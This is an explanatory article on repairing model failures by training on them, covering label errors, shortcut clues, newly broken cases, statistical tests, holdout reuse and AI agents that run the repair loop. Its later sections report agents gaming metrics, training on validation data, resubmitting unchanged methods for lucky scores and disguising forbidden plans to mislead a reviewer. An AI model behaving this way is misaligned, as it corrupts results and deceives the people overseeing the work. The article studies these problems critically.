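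One of the researchers then checked 100 failures by hand and found that only 45 were clear model errors. In 37 the stored answer was wrong, and 18 were ambiguous. Training on those 37 would have taught the model to give answers that contradict the picture. Wrong labels are more common among failures, as the formula for label errors predicts. The same researcher disagreed with the stored answer in 16.6% of pairs drawn regardless of whether the model had failed on them.

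The repair had three main parts:

1. **Filter the failures.** Three other models, Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, answer each question from the image without seeing the stored answer. A pair stays only if at least two of the three agree with the stored answer on both questions.
2. **Write corrective answers.** Software turns the stored annotation into a sentence that gives the answer and then the fact, such as "No, there is one truck, not six." The first word counts double in training, because it would otherwise carry only about 9% of the weight.
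3. **Add replay.** The researchers mixed 12,000 repair pairs with 12,000 general examples. For two thirds of these, the target was the original model's own response. Without replay, the model lost 8 to 15 points on three of the benchmarks that the researchers used during development.

The filter kept a third of the failures it judged. Among the 100 audited failures, it kept only one of the 37 with wrong labels but also discarded 15 of the 45 model errors. In 12 of those 15, most of the judges contradicted a stored answer that the researcher considered right. The filter may therefore remove some of the failures that strong models share. It may also be less accurate on other failures, since the researchers calibrated it on these 100.

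### Six tests of the same repair

The table shows how often the original and repaired models got both answers in a pair right. The figures for the repaired model are averages over several training runs.

| Test | Original model | Repaired model | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out failures | 10.0% | 82.8% | Whether the repair works on new images |
| The same failures, reworded | 25.1% | 75.4% | Whether it depends on the wording used in training |
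| The same failures with a black image | 1.9% | 47.5% | How much the model can answer without seeing the picture |
| Pairs drawn regardless of failure | 87.4% | 92.4% | Newly broken cases as well as repaired ones |
| Matching captions to two images | 74.3% | 49.6% | Damage to a task outside the repair |
| New photos of one object under another | 84.5% | 26.4% | Damage on photos from another source |

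The original model had failed every held-out pair, but it passed 10.0% of them when the researchers slightly changed the instruction before the question. It passed 25.1% when they reworded the questions, which also changed some of the numbers in the counting questions. The repair therefore added about 50 points on the reworded pairs, rather than the 75 it would have added if the original model had still failed them all.

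A simple classifier that saw only the text of the questions got 73.2% of the held-out failures right. Some of its clues came from how the software worded the questions. For example, the software used the singular for a count of one ("Is there exactly one toilet in the image?") and the plural for any other count ("Are there exactly six toilets in the image?"). Answering yes to singular questions and no to plural ones solves 78.7% of the held-out counting pairs.

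Other clues came from selecting failures. About 94% of the negation pairs in the training set concerned objects that were in the picture, so the answer to a question like "Is there no dog?" was nearly always no. The text classifier solved 93.7% of the held-out negation failures, but only 50.0% of negation pairs drawn whether or not the model had failed on them. Splitting by image, as Qi and Wang did, does not help, because both sides of the split contain the same clues.

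The classifier's score shows how much the wording reveals, but not how much the repaired model relied on it. The result with black images suggests the model needed the picture for many of the pairs. But a black image is an unusual input, so 47.5% is only a rough guide.

### What the held-out failures could not show

For the fourth test, one of the researchers labeled 747 pairs without seeing the stored answers or any model's output. Qi and Wang also tested a copy of the model that they had trained on unfiltered failures:

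| Question type | Text classifier | Original model | Trained on unfiltered failures | Trained on filtered failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 70.7% | 95.9% | 90.0% | 96.6% |
| Colors | 54.0% | 88.0% | 81.6% | 90.3% |
| Counting | 94.0% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Positions | 68.0% | 66.7% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Negation | 50.0% | 88.7% | 37.8% | 79.7% |
| All | 67.3% | 87.4% | 80.8% | 92.4% |

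Nearly all of the improvement came from questions about position, mainly above and below. Accuracy also rose, from 70.8% to 97.5%, on position pairs where the wording pointed to the wrong answer, which shows that the model learned to use the picture for position questions. However, the test covers fairly clear cases, because the researcher labeled 372 position pairs and kept 150, mostly dropping pairs whose answers were unclear from the image or whose two questions had the same answer.

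The repaired model answered 88.9% of the held-out negation failures correctly, but its overall accuracy on negation fell. The entire drop came from negation questions about objects that weren't in the picture, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 65.9%. Such questions were rare among the failures, so the model had learned to give the answer that is correct for objects in the picture. A set of old failures also can't reveal new errors, because those occur only on cases that the old model got right.

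The model trained without the filter was worse overall than the original and got only 4.0% of the negations about absent objects right. The researchers could not have seen this from the four development benchmarks for which they report both versions' scores, because the filtered and unfiltered models scored within 0.7 points of each other on every one.

Qi and Wang also trained a copy on 12,000 pairs that passed the same filter but were drawn at random, whether or not the model had failed on them. It scored 92.0% on the hand-labeled pairs, compared with 92.8% for the matching run on failures, a difference that could be due to chance. On held-out failures, it scored 73.4% against 82.8%. Selecting failures therefore mostly improved the score on other failures. The judges accepted 72.5% of the random pairs but only 33.1% of the failures, so each usable random pair took less than half as many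 judgments. This comparison rests on one training run, but it suggests that checking the answers and choosing the question types mattered more than selecting failures.

### Damage outside the repair

In the two-image test, the model sees two images that differ in one spatial relation and must pick the right image for each of two opposite captions. The original model usually described both images first, in a median of 131 tokens. The repaired model answered in two tokens and often picked the same image for both captions. A copy trained only on the replay examples fell to 48.4%, so this damage can occur without the repair pairs.

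Asking the repaired model to describe the images before answering recovered 10.7 points on average. Adding two-image examples to the replay data recovered 12.4, but the gain ranged from 2.6 to 28.9 points across five training runs. A team that had trained only once and happened to get the best run would have thought the problem was solved.

The damage on "under" photos was narrower. For a photo of a scarf under a table, for example, the model should answer yes to "In the image, is there a scarf under a table?" and no to the same question with "on". The repaired model nearly always got the "under" question right, but it also answered yes to the "on" question for 70.3% of these photos. None of the repair questions had used the word "under".

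When the researchers asked about the same photos using "below" and "above", the repaired model answered correctly for 99.6% of them. It also picked the correct caption from four options for every photo. The model could still detect where the objects were, but training had damaged its yes/no answers for particular words. A test that used only captions would have missed this damage.

### Counting fixed and newly broken cases

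A newly broken case is an example that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Researchers call it a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of newly broken cases divided by all examples:

negative flip rate = newly broken cases / all examples

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, instead divide by the number of examples that the old model got right, which gives a higher figure. In the night-photo example described earlier, the original model got 900 of 1,000 photos right, and the repaired model got 12 of those 900 wrong. That is 1.2% of all the photos and 1.3% of those the original model got right. The gap is much wider when the old model was right only half the time.

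Suppose a repair fixes 60 of 1,000 examples and breaks 40, so that accuracy rises by two points. McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be due to chance. It ignores the 900 examples on which both versions were right or both were wrong, since these don't help to tell the versions apart. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, where b and c are the two counts:

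χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The result is 19²/100 = 3.61, just below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses, treats each changed example as a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 is then about 5.7%. The team therefore has some evidence of an improvement but should test more examples before relying on it.

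The number of broken cases matters as much as the net gain. The night-photo repair fixed 30 photos and broke 12. Its net gain of 1.8 points is smaller but clearly significant, with χ² = 17²/42 = 6.9.

McNemar's test is valid only on examples that the team selected without looking at the old model's results. If the engineer in the first example applied it to only the 150 old failures, they would count 25 fixed and none broken, and a useless change would look highly significant. On all 1,000 questions, they would count about 25 fixed and 25 broken.

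The test also gives every example equal weight. A team may reject a significant improvement if the newly broken cases include common requests or dangerous mistakes, so someone should read those cases.

On multiple-choice tests, some newly broken cases are just lucky guesses that did not repeat. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) estimates their share as

(error rate before / (k − 1)) × error rate after

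where k is the number of options. With four options and an accuracy that rises from 70% to 75%, this is (0.30/3) × 0.25, or 2.5% of the questions. The formula assumes that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, which is doubtful for language models that tend to prefer the same wrong option.

### Reducing newly broken cases

Even retraining the same network from a different random start can break many cases, according to *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021). One remedy is to give more weight during training to the examples that the old model got right. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, proposed a simpler method for models retrained on new data. It mixes the weights of the two versions:

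final weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

In their experiments, this reduced the number of newly broken cases while keeping the new model's gain in accuracy. The mixed model also takes no more compute to run.

For language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to keep the new version compatible with the old one. This cut newly broken cases by up to about 40%. Newly broken cases were most common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one, as is usual after a targeted repair.

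A team could also keep the old model and send it the questions on which the new one is likely to have got worse. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of this in five updates of open models. The new model's low confidence was the best sign for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, adding a measure of how differently the two versions rated the same answer often helped. No sign was best for every update, so a team would need to test which one works for its own models. Using the signs that compare versions also means running both.

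*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lets a model decline to answer and sets a limit in advance on how many originally correct answers can be lost this way. It uses held-out images to choose when the model should decline, so that few are lost.

### When a development set wears out

A team that tries many repairs and keeps the one with the best score is partly selecting for luck. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the team scores each on 1,000 development examples. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 91.8% on average. Versions of one model usually share most of their errors, so the best score is usually inflated by less than this.

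Small sets make this much worse. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an AI agent whose model scored 52% on a sample of 50 questions, up from 44% in the previous round. The margin of error with 50 questions is about 14 points either way, but the agent took the gain for a real improvement and spent six more rounds of training trying to match the 52%.

Score inflation can also build up when each decision depends on earlier results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated examples with 10,000 meaningless features and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. They chose 500 features that seemed to predict the label in both the training set and a separate holdout set of 10,000 examples. A classifier built from these features scored over 63% on the holdout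 set because they had already used that set to choose the features.

In practice, reuse often does less harm than this. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI agents improve models on eight tasks, and on some tasks the agents tried up to several hundred versions. When the agents saw only validation scores, the results on a hidden set stayed close to those scores. They also cite earlier work in which researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Models were less accurate on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over.

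The result changed when the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximize the validation score at all costs. In 38 of 102 saved versions, the validation result was more than 10% better than the one on hidden data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. People doing error analysis also read the examples but normally don't train on them, so their risk of an inflated validation score probably lies between the two conditions. That is a good reason to keep some of the validation data unread, as in Ng's Blackbox set.

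The safest remedy is fresh data, which a product team can often get by labeling a new sample of recent use. If labels are scarce, the team can split them into sets for different purposes. *AIRA_2* (2026) uses one set to score candidates during the search, a second to choose the final version, and a third to test it. Its agents never see the labels.

Another remedy is to reveal less about each result. Bertran and colleagues told some agents only whether a new version had beaten the best one so far, and these agents did as well as those that saw exact scores. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, works on the same principle:

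1. The program measures each new model on both the training set and the holdout set.
2. If the two scores are close, it reports the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the holdout score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result, but it used looser settings than the mathematical guarantee requires. The method is also less suited to large neural networks because they often score far higher on their training data than on new data, so nearly every query would use up some of the budget.

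### The checks in order

1. Before designing the repair, set aside some failures, split by source document or image, and a random sample of ordinary examples. Check the stored answers in both by hand.
2. Run the old model again on the held-out failures, using the same prompt and the same number of attempts as for the new one.
3. Look for shortcuts by rewording the questions, hiding the image, or training a simple classifier on the text alone.
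4. Compare both models on the random sample. Count fixed and newly broken cases for each type of question, apply McNemar's test, and read the broken ones.
5. Test tasks and data sources that the repair did not target.
6. To find out whether targeting helped, train another copy on the same amount of equally well-checked random data, and repeat both runs with different random seeds.
7. Use the test set once, after choosing the final version.

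## Letting AI agents run the whole loop

In the projects described so far, software did some steps of the loop and people did the rest. The teacher model in VisionPsy-Nano looked for its student's weaknesses and wrote questions about them, but researchers decided what to train on and whether the result was good enough. An AI agent can now make those decisions too. It examines the failures, decides what caused them, builds the training data, starts the training, checks the new score and repeats the process.

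An agent can run the loop far more often than a person, so it is more likely to find good repairs, as well as changes that score well only because the measurement is flawed. For example, training on failures raised Qwen3-VL's repair accuracy but made other answers worse, and an agent told only to maximize repair accuracy would have kept that change.

DataEnvGym (2024) was an early testbed in which an agent generates training data for a student model and revises the data after seeing the student's results. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) states that DataEnvGym's rules do not enforce a separation between training and evaluation data, and introduces a stricter test.

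### What the agents could change

In RSIBench-Data, an agent has 16 hours and $500 worth of training to improve Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a base model, which has had little or no training in following instructions. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent builds a set of training examples and picks training settings from a permitted list.
2. A shared service fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on them.
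3. A second service runs the new version on a benchmark and returns its score, along with a record of what it did on each task.
4. The agent revises its data or stops.

The base model, training program, test environment and scoring rule stay fixed. All agents use Claude Opus 4.8 to write worked solutions for their training examples. An agent may diagnose the benchmark failures, but it may not train the base model on the benchmark's tasks or answers, or on records of attempts at those tasks.

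At the end, the agent chooses one version, and the service then retests it on the same tasks the agent saw scores for in earlier rounds. Retesting removes the benefit of a lucky run, but not the benefit of fitting the data to those particular tasks. Luck alone can change a score a lot. One version scored 64% on a set of science questions during the search and 52% on the retest.

### How much the trained models improved

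Meng and colleagues tested two models in Anthropic's Claude Code and two in OpenAI's Codex, both of which are programs for running coding agents. The table shows the final scores of the models that each agent trained:

| Benchmark | Base model | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12% | 46% | 35% | 33% | 42% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7% | 5% | 22% | 15% | 6% |
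| SWE-Bench Pro | 0% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 61% | 56% | 52% | 65% | 64% |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 30% | 41% | 49% | 53% | 33% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 1% | 10% | 6% | 20% | 12% |

The trained model beat the base model in 20 of the 24 runs, and its average gain across all 24 was about ten points. Each figure comes from one run on at most 100 tasks, so differences of a few points, such as those on GPQA Diamond, may be due to chance. Faulty tests may also have caused some of the failures the agents studied, since audits found many such tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

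The table also doesn't show how much a simple fixed recipe would have gained. A base model has a lot to learn about using tools and finishing tasks, so almost any reasonable data might help. A smaller experiment supports this suspicion. In it, an agent running on Kimi K2.6 tried to improve Kimi K2.6 itself, which already follows instructions well. The agent's first scored version solved 8% of a sample of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, partly because the agent's software had dropped the tools' replies from the training examples. Fixing that raised the score to 21%, but the original model had scored 33%.

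To check whether training itself was causing the damage, the agent then trained a version with a single tiny update on one short example, which barely changed the model. This version should have scored about 33% but scored 22%, the best of any version. Chance or some difference in the test setup may therefore explain much of the apparent damage.

### Whether later rounds helped

In 14 of the 24 runs, a later attempt scored higher than the first. Meng and colleagues take this as a sign that agents can learn from feedback, but the count alone is not evidence of learning, because more attempts also mean more chances of a high score. The median run had between four and five valid attempts. If attempts had differed only by luck, a later one would have beaten the first in 75% to 80% of runs of that length, ignoring ties, which is more than the observed 58%.

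The paper also emphasizes that, of the 23 runs that continued after reaching their best score, 18 ended on a lower score and five matched it. None could have ended higher, because the higher score would then have been the best. Still, the finding does show that agents often kept spending money without making progress. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they spent between $24 and $97 after their best attempt.

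Single runs give better evidence that revising the data can work. On AIME, Sonnet 5's first eight valid attempts all scored 15% or less, and the ninth scored 55%. That jump is too large to be luck, though the paper can't establish which change produced it.

The paper also doesn't establish whether diagnosis or trial and error produced the gains. Meng and colleagues read the records and found that agents in stronger runs tended to identify the right weakness, check the training examples by running them or comparing answers, and match the examples to the behavior being tested. They describe these as observations, not proven causes. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some agents only the scores and others the full record of failures.

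The closest thing to such a test varied how much Sonnet 5 reasoned while working on SWE-bench Verified. With more reasoning, it made one fewer valid attempt, but its final model scored 52% instead of 35%. This suggests that thinking about the data can help more than another attempt. However, there was only one run at each setting, and the run with more reasoning spent more than twice as much on training.

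### Repairing ten alignment failures

An alignment failure occurs when a model behaves in a way its developers don't want, such as lying under pressure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten of these failures to repair in open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees), hallucination, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

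Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Unlike in RSIBench-Data, they could change the training method as well as the data. For each idea, an agent wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any result, and a monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

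share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes half of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by fitting one benchmark.

The top method for each failure also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The improvements largely held up in Petri, a tool in which one language model tries to provoke bad behavior over several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

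For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 remedies for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human idea, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and they supplied only about four ideas per failure, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

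A second experiment is more informative about whether agents need human guidance. In it, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

The agents did little of the error reading that earlier sections describe. They received a definition of the failure, the benchmarks' names and current scores, and a hint for each benchmark, but never saw the test questions or the model's answers to them. They relied heavily on published remedies. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on an earlier paper by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

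### Side effects and cheating

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. This check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points, because each test used only 200 or 300 questions and a drop counted only if the margins of error of the old and new scores didn't overlap. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but drops for all ten methods suggest real damage. Comparing the original and changed models question by question, as McNemar's test does, would have been more sensitive.

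The researchers also searched the agents' records for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to mislead the reviewer (some cases fell into more than one group). None of the 39 became a reported method. The true number may be higher, since Claude Opus 4.8 did both the cheating and the final check for it, and a model may overlook tricks it classifies as reasonable.

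### Why "well-characterized" matters

The agents started from failures that people had already found, named and learned to measure. For every benchmark, the researchers read about 25 questions and 25 model responses to check that the stored answers were right and that the questions provoked the intended behavior. They also decided which behaviors to group together, and treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate problems because a fix for one may not work for the other. People therefore did the collecting and grouping steps of the loop before the agents took over.

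When agents optimized a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to new tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work toward if a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

### Removing the bottleneck or moving it

Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research has more promising directions than people to pursue them, and that agents can relieve the shortage. Their agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers.

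Agents can also be good at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the problems and the way they were scored were also fixed in advance.

Others expect choosing measures and judging results to become the bottleneck. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even without sabotage, automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that both people and agents miss. A team would then trust a model it had failed to align. Arcadia Impact's case studies in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* show how this can start. In one run, a researcher who knew the task well missed that an agent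 had spent some of its time gaming the metric. In another, the agents reached the maximum score immediately, so the metric could no longer separate good ideas from bad ones.

If models could judge research well, they could take over some of this work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they can, using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals written by a language model. A model had to pick the proposal that an experienced researcher had scored at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. Most models were near the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

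With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of models means little. It is clearer that Fable 5 did worse when both proposals answered the same research question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

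The comparison also gives people an advantage, because they discussed the proposals with a colleague and then revised their scores. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators agreed it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked the proposals over.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026 instead of asking for opinions. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison measures how well models predict other researchers' choices, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count against them.

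Having people do the judging instead does not solve the problem either. Before their discussions, the researchers in TASTE agreed on only 53% of pairs, little better than chance. Afterwards, agreement was clearly above chance only when a researcher reported strong confidence, which happened in 65 of 353 comparisons.
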